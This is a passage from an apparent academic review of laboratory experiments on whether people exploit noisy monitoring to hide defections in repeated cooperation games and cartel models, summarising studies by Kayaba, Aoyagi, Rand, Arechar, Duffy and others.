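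Each subject played five supergames, with a new random pairing for each. Mutual cooperation paid 60 points each and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector got 70 and a lone cooperator 5. Defecting therefore gained a player 10 points, or 9 yen, in the current round, which corresponds to *g* = *l* = 2/9. The continuation probability was 29/30, and supergames lasted between 7 and 49 rounds. Kayaba and colleagues chose a small temptation to defect and long supergames so that cooperation could be an equilibrium even when signals were 70% accurate.

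| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C in round 1 | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| C in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| C after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| C after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Observed responsiveness | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Required responsiveness | 0.235 | 0.470 |

Subjects responded slightly less strongly to the less accurate signals, when they should have responded twice as strongly. The most cooperative subjects can distort these averages because they see more good signals, so Kayaba and colleagues also calculated each subject's responsiveness separately. The averages across subjects were 0.297 with accurate signals and 0.247 with inaccurate ones. Subjects therefore punished somewhat more than necessary when signals were accurate, but only about half as much as necessary when they were inaccurate.

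If partners respond only to the latest signal, a player who always cooperates with the average subject would earn about 54 points per round at 90% accuracy, while one who always defects would earn about 48. At 70% accuracy, always defecting would earn more, about 44 points compared with 40 for always cooperating. Over the roughly 150 rounds of a session, the difference comes to about 500 yen.

Longer punishments would reduce this gain, and a count of responses to the latest signal would partly miss them. But Kayaba and colleagues estimate that when signals were 70% accurate, only 13% of subjects used strategies that punish for more than one round. Defecting therefore probably did raise earnings, and by a much larger proportion than in most of the Harvard treatments, where the best exploitative strategies gained only fractions of a cent.

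### Whether subjects took the gain

A subject at 70% accuracy had to defect in every round to collect the whole gain. An estimated 4.5% did, compared with none at 90% accuracy. Including the other strategies that Kayaba and colleagues class as non-cooperative raises the shares to 11.8% at 70% accuracy and 1.2% at 90%. Most of these players defected heavily from the start, so they had no cooperative history to exploit. The list of strategies did not include the false cooperator.

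Defection after a good signal increased much more, from 7.6% of choices to 27.4%. Opportunism may explain some of these defections, since the partner seemed to be cooperating and the noisy signals offered plenty of cover. But Kayaba and colleagues counted all choices after a good signal, including those of subjects who had defected in the previous round or had seen bad signals earlier. A good signal was also much weaker evidence of cooperation at 70% accuracy.

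Bayes' rule gives the chance that the partner had really cooperated, using the overall cooperation rates as the starting point:

| Latest signal | Accuracy | Chance that the partner had played C | Subjects who then played C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Good | 70% | 78% | 73% |
| Bad | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| Bad | 70% | 39% | 44% |

After good signals, subjects cooperated nearly as often as their partners probably had. The increase in defection is about what one would expect if subjects reciprocated and allowed for the signal's accuracy. After bad signals, they cooperated more often than this would predict, especially at 90% accuracy. The calculation ignores what subjects had learned in earlier rounds, and some may have been exploiting their partners, but exploitation is not needed to explain the increase.

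Changes over the session also count against widespread exploitation. Cooperation at 70% accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher in the fifth supergame than in the first, and cooperation after a good signal rose by 6 or 7 points. Both increases are statistically significant. If subjects had been discovering that defection paid, cooperation at this accuracy should have fallen with experience.

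Subjects had little chance to discover the gain, though. They could not see their points during play, because the points depended on both players' real actions. Like the Harvard subjects, they could not be sure from one observation whether a partner had retaliated, and five supergames gave them few opportunities to compare strategies. The experiment shows that people did not find and take a moderate gain under these conditions, but not that they would refuse one they knew about.

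Kayaba and colleagues conclude that people have motives for retaliating beyond maximizing their payoff. In a 2016 version of the study, they proposed a theory based on naivety and reciprocity to explain the pattern. In New York, subjects responded most strongly under perfect monitoring, and Aoyagi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may be readier to react when their partner's intention is clear. A player with such motives would punish too little when the signals are poor, which is when a defector most needs deterring.

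### Leniency by counting or by chance

The two research groups disagree about how lenient players decide when to punish. In New York, Aoyagi and colleagues found that subjects under private monitoring favoured strategies with a longer memory, such as Sum2 and Grim3. Fudenberg and colleagues had also stressed strategies that wait for a second or third defection. On this view, a lenient player leaves a bad signal unpunished because it is the first. Kayaba and colleagues argue instead that most lenient players look only at the latest signal and decide at random whether to punish it.

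New York subjects who had cooperated and then saw a bad private signal cooperated again 47% of the time. This average could mean that about half of them always let a first bad signal pass and the rest never did, or that every subject chose at random with roughly equal odds. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to follow the same subjects through many bad signals. A player who counts bad signals responds differently to the second in a row than to the first, whereas a player who randomizes treats both alike.

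Kayaba and colleagues used strategy frequency estimation, as the earlier studies had done, but added a large set of random strategies to the list. In these strategies, *r*(c) and *r*(d) vary from 0 to 1 in steps of one-eighth, with *r*(c) at least as large as *r*(d). They call this family "generous tit-for-tat", although the name usually refers to players who cooperate after every good signal and some bad ones. Their family also includes players who ignore the signals, including those who always cooperate or always defect.

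| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, whole family | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, only players who respond to signals | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| Lenient strategies with a longer memory | 37.5% | 21.0% |

The estimates favour randomization, but not decisively. The gap between the share of players who respond to the latest signal and the share with a longer memory is not statistically significant at 90% accuracy and only marginally so at 70%. The most common strategy at 90% accuracy, with a share of 15.6%, combines randomization with a longer memory by waiting for two bad signals in a row and then punishing half the time. The shares also depend on the data used. When Kayaba and colleagues included the last four supergames instead of the last three, the share with a longer memory at 70% accuracy rose from 21% to 28%.

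They checked the method on artificial data from a population in which about a third each played tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and one version of generous tit-for-tat. It recovered the shares of the first two strategies exactly and assigned a few of the generous tit-for-tat players, who randomize, to closely related strategies. The method can therefore distinguish players who count bad signals from players who randomize when each player follows one rule throughout. But a real subject might play tit-for-tat in one supergame and tit-for-two-tats in the next. That subject would respond to some first bad signals and not others, and could easily pass for a player who randomizes.

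The larger list also changes how the method treats unprovoked defections. Earlier estimates counted the random defections of a player like JOSS as mistakes, but the Tokyo list includes players who cooperate after at most seven-eighths of good signals. These players make up about 31% of subjects when signals are 90% accurate and 58% when they are 70% accurate. The estimated rate of mistakes is correspondingly low, at about 2% and 5%, compared with 11% to 15% in New York.

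Much of what one study classifies as error may thus count as deliberate randomization in another. A subject who defects after one in eight good signals could be exploiting the partner, doubting the signal or not paying attention, and neither label identifies which. Since *r*(c) depends only on the latest signal, the estimate also doesn't show whether these defections followed a long cooperative history.

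A clean record protects a defector against partners who count bad signals but not against partners who randomize, so an opportunist needs to know which account of leniency is right. Defecting on partners who randomize pays only if they respond too weakly on average, as they did at 70% accuracy. Kayaba and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly why their estimates differ from those of Fudenberg and colleagues, since the payoffs, continuation probability and signals all differed too. The New York treatment with private signals is closer to Kayaba and colleagues' experiment, and Aoyagi and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could repeat the estimation there with random strategies included.

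## Experiments that change how well a defection can be traced

A defection is attributable when others can trace it, with high probability, to a particular player's choice. They need to know who caused the bad result and whether that player intended it. In New York and Tokyo, every signal was about one particular player. Stigler's sellers had less information, because any rival, or none, might have caused a fall in orders.

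Better tracing could raise cooperation by making it riskier to defect for gain, so that fewer players try it. It could also protect players who have done nothing wrong, so that fewer relationships break down by mistake. Only the first effect would suggest that players had been using noise to hide defections.

### Price wars in which nobody has cheated

Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of a cartel shows how costly punishment becomes when a signal does not identify a culprit. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, summarize how it works:

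1. Each firm holds back its output to keep the market price high.
2. All firms see the price, which also moves with demand, but not each other's output.
3. As long as the price stays above an agreed threshold, they continue to hold back.
4. If the price falls below the threshold, they all produce the larger, competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods, and then return to holding back.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, because the threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable. Weak demand therefore causes every price war, and the firms know this. They start one anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could cheat without being punished.

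Economists have tested the model on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, Glenn Ellison's 1994 study found that the cartel kept prices closer to the monopoly level than earlier researchers had thought. Ellison also found that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and that some members had secretly cut prices, which should not happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

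### The cost of not knowing who defected

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin identified a condition under which patient players can avoid most of this waste. Different players' deviations must be statistically distinguishable, meaning that a defection by Ann must change the signal probabilities differently from a defection by Bob. If a signal suggests that Ann defected, she can make amends by cooperating for a while as Bob defects, which gives Bob part of what she loses. If the signal is equally likely whichever of them defected, compensating Bob would reward him for defecting himself, so the two have to punish each other equally and nobody gains what they lose.

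The game that Aoyagi and Fréchette studied shows how much this matters. Let *L* be the number of times likelier a very low signal becomes when one of two cooperators defects. If the two players always act alike, their result for the highest average payoff they can sustain simplifies to

1 − *g*/(*L* − 1).

With *g* = 1/3 and *L* = 1.65, this is 0.49, about half the value of mutual cooperation. The expression does not depend on the continuation probability δ, because more patient players can deter defection with fewer price wars but lose more from each one, and the two effects cancel out. Once δ is high enough for cooperation to be possible, raising it further does not increase these players' payoff. If their deviations were distinguishable, sufficiently patient players could get payoffs as close to 1 as they liked. Players who treat each other unequally can sometimes do better than the formula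 allows, but strangers would find such an arrangement hard to reach.

### A shared signal that does not identify the defector

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the theory on 240 students at Ohio State University. The payoffs corresponded to *g* = 1/3 and *l* = 1/9, and δ was 0.9. After each round, both players saw the same number, which included a random amount added by the computer. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected, no matter which, and 16 if both had defected. Subjects saw their earnings only at the end of each supergame, so they could not use them to work out what their partner had done.

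In the table, the error rate is the chance that the number falls on the wrong side of 19, the midpoint between the averages for mutual cooperation and a single defection. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error rate | Highest payoff in theory | Average payoff observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact signal) | 0% | 1 | 0.85 |
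| 1.4 | 18% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 39% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 45% | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 50% | 0 | 0.27 |

Payoffs were almost the same across treatments in the first supergame but differed substantially by the third. Subjects learned to cooperate at the three lowest noise levels and learned not to cooperate in the other treatments.

The fall in payoffs had different causes at different noise levels. Up to a standard deviation of 5.7, noise had no significant effect on cooperation in the first round, so the losses came later, after low numbers had begun to appear. Mistaken punishment could easily account for these later losses. Aoyagi and Fréchette estimate that in most treatments subjects cooperated when the latest number was above some threshold and defected when it was below. At a standard deviation of 5.7, two faithful cooperators who both used a threshold of 19 would start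 punishing each other in 39% of rounds.

At a standard deviation of 14.1, many more subjects defected from the first round. They had no cooperative history to exploit, and no equilibrium supported cooperation. The treatment without signals gives the best evidence on defection for its own sake, because subjects who see nothing cannot punish by mistake. Payoffs in that treatment were even lower than the 0.42 that Aoyagi and Fréchette observed when subjects saw their partner's action but changed partners every round. Removing all risk of discovery evidently led many people to defect, although some may have defected because they expected their partner to.

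Subjects also made little attempt to work out who was responsible for a low number. A player who has just defected should expect a lower number and not blame the partner for it, but in most treatments the best-fitting rule did not adjust for the player's own defection. Aoyagi and Fréchette conclude that subjects used the number more as a cue to switch together, as Green and Porter's firms use the price, than as evidence about their partner.

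The experiment varied the amount of noise, but one player's defection always looked the same as the other's. It probably also understates the problem that a cartel faces. In a pair, a cooperator who sees a low number knows that either her partner defected or she had bad luck. In a cartel of ten firms, a cooperating firm couldn't tell which of the other nine had defected, if any had.

### More evidence or a faster response

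*Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) tested the trade-off between gathering more evidence and responding quickly in eighteen sessions of 16 subjects each at Tilburg University. Two firms each produced three or four units per period and saw only the market price. If one firm overproduced, the expected price fell by 1, while random shocks had a standard deviation of 1.3. The payoffs correspond to *g* = 1 and *l* = 1/2.

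Depending on the treatment, firms could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. If a firm averages the prices since its last decision to judge whether one firm cheated or none did, it will be wrong about 35%, 29% or 25% of the time, respectively. In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium only when firms can change output every two periods. If they can change it every period, they act on too little evidence and punish each other by mistake too often. If they must wait three periods, a firm that cheats gains too much before the others can respond.

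Without communication, subjects cooperated in only 28%, 24% and 23% of periods in the three treatments, and the differences were not significant. Bigoni and colleagues then let pairs chat for two minutes before each supergame, and cooperation rose to 70%, 74% and 66%. With chat, pairs in the middle treatment kept up their initial cooperation for an average of 5.9 periods, compared with about three in the other two. After adjusting for the lengths of the supergames, the researchers found significantly more cooperation in the middle treatment, as the theory predicts. This effect was far smaller than the effect of chat.

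The chat helped mainly by getting pairs to start cooperating. Most of its effect was already present in the first period, where average cooperation rose from 28% to 84%. But it may also have reduced mistaken punishment. Pairs discussed leniency in 19% of chats when firms could change output every period, 10% in the middle treatment and 5% in the slowest. One subject wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". A partner who planned to cheat would send the same message as an honest one. But in the two faster treatments, pairs who discussed leniency went on to cooperate for longer than other pairs, which suggests that few subjects were preparing an excuse for cheating.

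### Making intentions visible

Rand and colleagues made deliberate defections fully traceable without removing the accidents. They kept the Harvard design of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which the computer reversed one move in eight, but showed subjects both the move their partner had chosen and the move the computer had carried out. Accidental defections still reduced the partner's points, but subjects could tell them from deliberate ones and so could not pass off a deliberate defection as an accident.

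They ran six new sessions with 128 subjects and compared the results with earlier sessions in which intentions were hidden. The table gives figures for two ratios of benefit to cost, 1.5 and 4. Leniency is again the share of subjects who kept cooperating after a first defection. Where intentions were visible, only intended defections count.

| | Ratio 1.5, hidden | Ratio 1.5, visible | Ratio 1.5, no errors | Ratio 4, hidden | Ratio 4, visible | Ratio 4, no errors |
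|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C in round 1 | 54% | 75% | 73% | 76% | 86% | 83% |
| C in all rounds | 32% | 60% | 49% | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Leniency | 29% | 28% | 15% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Always defect (estimated) | 29% | 18% | 18% | 23% | 10% | 7% |

At both ratios, letting subjects see their partner's intended move restored cooperation to about the level of a game without errors. When the intended move and the outcome differed, subjects' next move matched the intended move 82% of the time.

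At ratio 4, making intentions visible seems to have both reduced mistaken punishment and strengthened deterrence. It narrowed the gap between first-round and overall cooperation from 17 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if accidents ended fewer relationships. Subjects punished 45% of first intended defections when they could see intentions, but only 34% of first Ds when they could not tell whether the D was intended. With hidden intentions, choosing D instead of C also raised the chance that the partner saw a D by only 75 percentage points. A deliberate defection therefore raised the risk of immediate retaliation by about 26 points when intentions were hidden and about 45 when they were visible.

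The clearest change in behaviour was that fewer subjects always defected. At ratio 1.5 they had a good reason to change, because always defecting was the most profitable strategy only when intentions were hidden. With visible intentions it earned 4.1 units per supergame, while tit-for-tat based on the partner's choices earned 5.5. But always defecting is not opportunistic defection, so this change does not show that other subjects had been slipping in defections after a spell of cooperation. Rand and colleagues did not include the false cooperator among the strategies they looked for, and they do not report how often subjects defected after a clean history.

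Some subjects still cared about outcomes. At a ratio of 1.5, an estimated 15% followed a strategy that held accidental defections against the partner. Rand and colleagues suggest that these subjects disliked falling behind, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. At a ratio of 4, about 19% overlooked a deliberate defection if the computer had by chance changed it to cooperation.

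### Signals that expose a lone defector

In Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, subjects could identify some defections by comparing two noisy signals. The experiment took place at the University of Konstanz, with δ = 0.8 and *g* = *l* = 0.8. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time, and both players saw both signals. The errors were independent in the control treatment. In the other treatment, the two signals were always identical if the players had chosen the same action, and independent otherwise.

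If Ann cooperates and the two signals differ, the players must have chosen different actions, so Ann knows that Bob defected. The signals differ after 68% of lone defections and never after mutual cooperation. Two players who cooperate until the signals differ, and then defect forever, will therefore never punish each other by mistake. Bao and colleagues calculate that this strategy is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.54. With independent errors, cooperation based on grim trigger would need a δ of 0.81, just above the actual value.

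Subjects understood the device, and an estimated 56% of them used strategies that reacted to differing signals. Most of these strategies never returned to cooperation. Yet overall cooperation was 78% with correlated errors and 79% with independent ones. The following table shows how often subjects who had cooperated in one round cooperated again in the next.

| Signals in the previous round | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
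|---|---|---|
| Both good | 95% | 91% |
| Bad about the partner only | 33% | 79% |
| Bad about both players | 71% | 86% |

Better tracing could spare few innocent players in this experiment because subjects in the control treatment seldom punished anyone. An estimated 76% of them cooperated whatever signals they saw. Correlating the signals mainly exposed real defectors to punishment, so cooperation fell faster, by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds compared with 9 in the control. It also did not fully protect innocent players. When both signals were bad, 29% of cooperators switched to D, even though a partner who cooperates 90% of the time would be innocent in about 92% of such cases.

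Defecting gained a player 8 points, or 16 euro cents, in the current round. Based on the rates at which partners responded to each pair of signals, the expected cost of retaliation in the next round was only about 1 point in the control treatment and about 5.6 points with correlated errors. With correlated errors, the full cost was probably higher than the gain, since most punishers did not return to C straight away. Yet subjects defected after two good signals only slightly more often in the control treatment, where hidden defection paid well, than with correlated errors (9% of cases versus 5%).

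This is better evidence of restraint than the Harvard experiment provides, because the gain was much larger. But subjects had chatted for two minutes before each supergame, and almost all of them had used the time to coordinate. Many probably felt bound by their agreement or liked their partner more after talking. In the experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, however, cooperation under noisy signals remained stable only if subjects could communicate before every round.

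### Asking the defector

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), subjects at the University of Nottingham had to send one of two messages with every move, stating which action they had chosen. The partner saw the message together with the move the computer carried out, again with one move in eight reversed. A subject whose C was reversed to D could explain the accident, but one who had chosen D could falsely give the same explanation. The experiment had 312 subjects and used benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 2.

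| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C in all rounds, without messages | 25% | 33% |
| C in all rounds, with messages | 21% | 44% |
| Messages that were true | 68% | 78% |
| Intended defections that the player admitted | 60% | 61% |
| The same, for the player's first defection in a supergame | 49% | 45% |
| Ds with the message "I chose C" that were real accidents | 8% | 24% |

Most messages were true, but largely because players who cooperate or retaliate have little reason to lie. Almost every lie came from a player who chose D and claimed to have chosen C. Over 90% of subjects lied at least once, and about half of first defections came with a lie. As a result, at least three-quarters of the apparent accidents that a subject read about were deliberate.

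The lie worked best after cooperation. At ratio 2, if the partner had cooperated and said so two rounds earlier, subjects cooperated 52% of the time after a D accompanied by the message "I chose C". They cooperated 29% of the time if the partner admitted the defection, and 16% if the partner had already made the same excuse in the round before. Subjects were right to take the record into account. When a partner chooses C 90% of the time and defects with a lie 5% of the time, the excuse is true in about 72% of cases, compared with an average of 24%, and an opportunist with a good record profits from that difference.

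These lies come closer to proving opportunistic defection than anything in the earlier experiments. They show that the player wanted the partner to mistake a choice for an accident, and they also meet Williamson's stricter standard of guile. But many of the liars had no cooperative history. In the first round, 40% of subjects at ratio 2 and 72% at ratio 1.5 chose D, so a large share of first defections came before any cooperation.

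Arechar and colleagues found that messages raised cooperation significantly at ratio 2. First-round cooperation rose by 13 percentage points and overall cooperation by 11, so messages seem to have made subjects more willing to start cooperating, but not to have made cooperation last longer. At ratio 1.5, where no simple equilibrium supported cooperation, messages if anything reduced it. Rand and colleagues had nearly doubled cooperation at the same ratio by showing subjects their partner's true intention. The two experiments drew on different subjects, but a message that could be false was a poor substitute for a reliable record of intentions.

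### Paying to inspect

Experiments can also let players check what their partner did. *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) studied inspections that sometimes cost money but were always accurate. Nobody could punish an innocent partner because of a false signal, so any change in behaviour had to come from the temptation to defect or the fear that a partner would.

In an experiment in Heidelberg, 152 subjects played 12 rounds of a trust game, in which only one side can exploit the other. The trustor either chose a safe option worth 15 tokens to each player or invested. After an investment, the trustee could split the proceeds, leaving the trustor with 30 tokens and the trustee with 25, or keep most of them, leaving the trustor with 5 and the trustee with 50. One group of trustors always saw what the trustee did. A second group could look for free, and a third had to pay 5 tokens each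 time they looked. Trustees never learned whether the trustor had looked.

| | Always visible | Free inspection | Inspection for 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the trustor invested | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Investments that the trustor inspected | – | 100% | 47% |

The fee halved the number of inspections without reducing trust. Trustors who had to pay usually inspected in the first rounds and only occasionally later, so a trustee who behaved well at first could defect later with less risk of discovery. Suppose a trustor stops investing for good after discovering that the trustee has kept the proceeds. Keeping them earns the trustee an extra 25 tokens at once but, if discovered, costs 10 in each remaining round. It therefore earns more than splitting to the end when at most two rounds remain if discovery is certain, or at most five if the trustor inspects 47% of the time.

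Trustees do not seem to have made much use of this longer window. They exploited 17% of investments when their actions were always visible, but only about 8% when inspection was costly, judging by trustors' average earnings of 290.3 tokens before fees. With 18 and 30 pairs in the two groups, chance could explain the difference, but there is no sign that cheating was more common with costly inspection. Goeschl and Jarke report that costly inspection shifted earnings towards trustees, but the fees that trustors paid account for part of that shift.

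The published version, Goeschl and Jarke (2017), adds a second fee level and a condition in which trustors could not observe trustees at all. Neither trust nor total earnings differed significantly between the conditions, and trustors' beliefs about their partners hardly changed. Pairs realized almost half of the possible gains even without observation. That figure measures only how often trustors invested, since an investment produces 55 tokens in total whether or not the trustee splits them. The division of the gains is better evidence of opportunism, and trustees received a larger share when information was poorer. Trustors who could not observe their trustees paid no fees, so if trustees in that condition also received a larger share, they must have exploited trustors more often.

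## Experiments that separate hidden defection from other causes

A trustee who keeps the money when nobody is looking may be taking advantage of the cover. But players also defect, and cooperation also falls, for reasons that have nothing to do with hiding. Three of them are easy to confuse with concealment:

| Explanation | Why the player defects | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The partner may mistake the defection for an accident | Hidden actions and future rounds |
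| Anticipation of the end | The player expects no further round in which the partner could retaliate | A last round, real or imagined |
| Slow learning | The player has not yet found out that cooperation pays | Random payoffs, even if actions are visible |
| Concern for appearances | The player wants to seem fair, and chance can take the blame | Hidden actions, even without future rounds |

An experimenter can test whether players defect because noise hides it by letting the partner see every action. If players still defect after a cooperative history, hiding can't explain all of the defection.

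### Defecting on a robot that sees everything

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had subjects play against a computer that followed grim trigger. The instructions explained this rule, and subjects had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Before each choice, the screen showed what the computer would play in that round. The game had no noise, so subjects could not pass off a defection as noise. They also had no reason to fear that the computer would defect first, and no human partner to feel sorry for.

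Each player earned 75 points from mutual cooperation and 30 from mutual defection, while a lone defector got 120 and a lone cooperator 15. This gives *g* = 1, so cooperating is better than defecting when δ is above 1/2. Because δ was constant within a supergame, cooperating at first and defecting later was never the best plan.

One group of students at the University of California, Irvine, played online and another played in the laboratory. A third group consisted of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each subject played 24 supergames, four at each of six continuation probabilities. Duffy and colleagues use "end-timing" to mean cooperating at first and then defecting for the rest of the supergame.

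| | Students online | Mechanical Turk | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Range of δ | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.85 |
| Subjects who did this at least once | 78% | 69% | 75% |
| Share of supergames, first half of session | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Share of supergames, second half of session | 14% | 12% | 13% |

These shares understate the behaviour because 11 of the 24 supergames lasted only one round, so subjects had no chance to switch. In the other 13, the average subject switched permanently from C to D about a fifth of the time.

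End-timing broadly became more common as δ rose. It occurred in about 17% of supergames at δ = 0.4 and 21% at δ = 0.67 among the online students, and in about 6% and 16% in the laboratory. But higher values of δ also make supergames longer, which gives subjects more chances to switch. Among supergames that lasted beyond the first round, the online rate fell from 34% to 21%, and the laboratory rate hardly changed (23% and 22%). The switches at δ = 0.4 are also easier to explain without opportunism, because defection was the right choice there from the start and a subject who had begun with C was correcting a mistake.

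At δ = 0.67, switching from C to D was a common mistake. About 70% of the laboratory subjects began with C, and roughly three in ten of those later switched to D permanently, in supergames of only two or three rounds. This is a switching rate of about one in five per round, far higher than the 5% to 8% of New York subjects who defected after a clean round.

A simple calculation shows how wrong these subjects must have been about the end. Defecting on the computer gains 45 points at once. If another round follows, it costs 45 points in that round and in every later one, or 45/(1 − δ) points on average. If *p* is the chance that the current round is the last, defection pays only when

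45 > (1 − *p*) × 45/(1 − δ), which simplifies to *p* > δ.

At δ = 0.85, a subject would have to be more than 85% sure that the supergame was about to end, although the true chance was always 15%.

Duffy and colleagues print the complete record of one laboratory subject who seems to have made this bet systematically. The table shows when the subject first defected in each supergame that lasted long enough.

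| δ | Average length in theory | Round of first defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3.0 | 3, 3 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 5, 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 6, 6, 7 |

The subject apparently worked out how long a supergame should last and defected when it reached that length. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, since a supergame that has already lasted five rounds is no more likely to end than a new one. The defection fell in the last round in four of the ten cases. But one supergame at δ = 0.8 ran to 15 rounds, and the subject earned 720 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

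Many subjects were also confused. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after the computer had started to punish them, which could only lose them points. These errors became rarer with practice, while end-timing became more common, and its increase was significant in both online groups. In those groups, subjects who scored well on a test of reflective reasoning cooperated less in later rounds, and low scorers showed no such pattern. End-timing was therefore probably a deliberate but bad plan for many subjects. The evidence from the laboratory group is weaker because test scores there did not predict end-timing.

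People may defect more readily against a computer than against a person, so these rates do not carry over directly to games between people, but they affect how to interpret a defection after a long run of cooperation. Duffy and colleagues note that Proto and colleagues, in an earlier study of pairs of human players, treated a defection right after mutual cooperation as a mistake. The player could also have defected because they expected the game to end soon, like the Harvard subject who thought it best to play B after about seven rounds. A noisy treatment therefore needs a noise-free comparison with the same δ and supergame lengths. The New York experiment had one, and noise made a difference of only about 2.5 percentage points.

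### Choosing separately for the last round

Duffy and colleagues' subjects had to guess when a supergame would end. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, instead asked subjects what they would do if the current round was the last and what they would do if it was not.

In their main treatment, 30 pairs at Tilburg University each played one supergame with δ = 0.6. One player in each pair moved first and the other responded. In every round, the first mover chose one action in case the game continued and another in case it ended. The second mover made four choices, one for each combination of the first mover's action and whether the game continued. The computer then determined whether the round was the last and carried out the choices that applied. Players learned only what their partner had done, not what the partner would have done otherwise.

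In this design, a second mover who chooses D in response to C knows that the partner is cooperating, so the defection can't be a precaution against being exploited. Most of the earlier experiments can't rule out that motive.

| Second mover's plan | If the game continues | If the round is the last | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | D | 33% |
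| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | C | C | 5% |
| Other | | | 13% |

Reputation builders, who cooperate only for the sake of future rounds, made 57% of second movers' cooperative moves. Players who always cooperated made 17% and strong reciprocators made 14%, so about 31% of cooperation clearly had other motives. The remaining 12% came from mixed plans.

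The full list of plans also shows how many cooperators would defect against a cooperating partner who could no longer punish them, even without noise to hide the defection. About 48% of plans answered C with C when the game continued, and seven in ten of those answered C with D when it ended.

Compared with that, the 8% defection rate after a clean round in New York is low. Noise there hid some defections, but a partner could still retaliate, and most subjects behaved as if that mattered. The comparison is rough because the Tilburg subjects played only one supergame and faced a larger temptation to defect (*g* ≈ 1.57). Cooperation was also harder to sustain there, since δ was just below the 0.61 that grim trigger requires.

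Reuben and Suetens also broke down the fall in cooperation at the end of a game. Across both roles, cooperation was about 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in other rounds. They attribute 18.6 points of this to first movers who expected their partner to defect, 13.6 to second movers who had been cooperating strategically, and less than one point to second movers who were reacting to more defection by first movers. The 18.6-point figure depends on a plausible inference about why first movers defected. Second movers hardly ever cooperated after a first mover defected, so first movers could not expect to exploit them and had little reason to defect except as a precaution.

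More than half of the fall was therefore pre-emptive. If players also expect their partners to defect more when actions are hidden, some of the fall in cooperation under noise will be pre-emptive too.

Asking people about hypothetical cases can change how they behave. In two further treatments, with 30 pairs each, players learned before each round whether it was the last. In one of these treatments, second movers also saw the first mover's action before responding. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the three treatments, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

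### Random payoffs with visible actions

In Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment, noise reduced cooperation even though it affected only the payoffs and nobody could hide an action. The 198 subjects in the repeated game played 20 supergames of ten rounds, each with a new partner, and they knew the length in advance. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10.5 cents and mutual defection 7.5, while a lone defector got 17.5 and a lone cooperator 0.5. In the random treatment, these numbers were the percentage chances of winning a dollar.

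Random payoffs also give players something extra to react to. For example, a pair might treat a lost lottery as a cue to stop cooperating. To check for this, Bereby-Meyer and Roth added a treatment in which subjects received the fixed amounts but also saw the results of lotteries that did not affect their pay.

| | Fixed payoffs | Fixed payoffs, irrelevant lotteries shown | Random payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
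| C in round 1, first supergame | 61% | 61% | 40% |
| C in round 1, last supergame | 93% | 92% | 48% |
| C in round 10, first supergame | 22% | 26% | 40% |
| C in round 10, last supergame | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| C after mutual cooperation and a lottery win | – | 87% | 83% |
| C after mutual cooperation and a lottery loss | – | 85% | 68% |

With fixed payoffs, subjects learned to cooperate at the start and to stop near the end. With random payoffs, they also learned to stop near the end but hardly learned to cooperate at the start. Subjects ignored the lotteries that did not count, so seeing a random result did not by itself change their behavior.

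Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain the difference by reinforcement, the tendency to repeat what has recently been rewarded. People learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time. Two cooperators in the random treatment each won nothing in about nine rounds out of ten, so the benefit of cooperating was hard to notice. In a repeated game, one player's slow learning also slows the others, because cooperation earns less while other players are still learning it.

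A second experiment supports this account. Another 172 subjects played 200 single rounds, changing partners after each one, so defection was always more profitable. Cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds with fixed payoffs, but took 180 rounds to fall that far with random payoffs. Randomness thus raised cooperation when subjects had to learn to defect and lowered it when they had to learn to cooperate. If random payoffs had simply made cooperation less attractive, they should have lowered it in both games.

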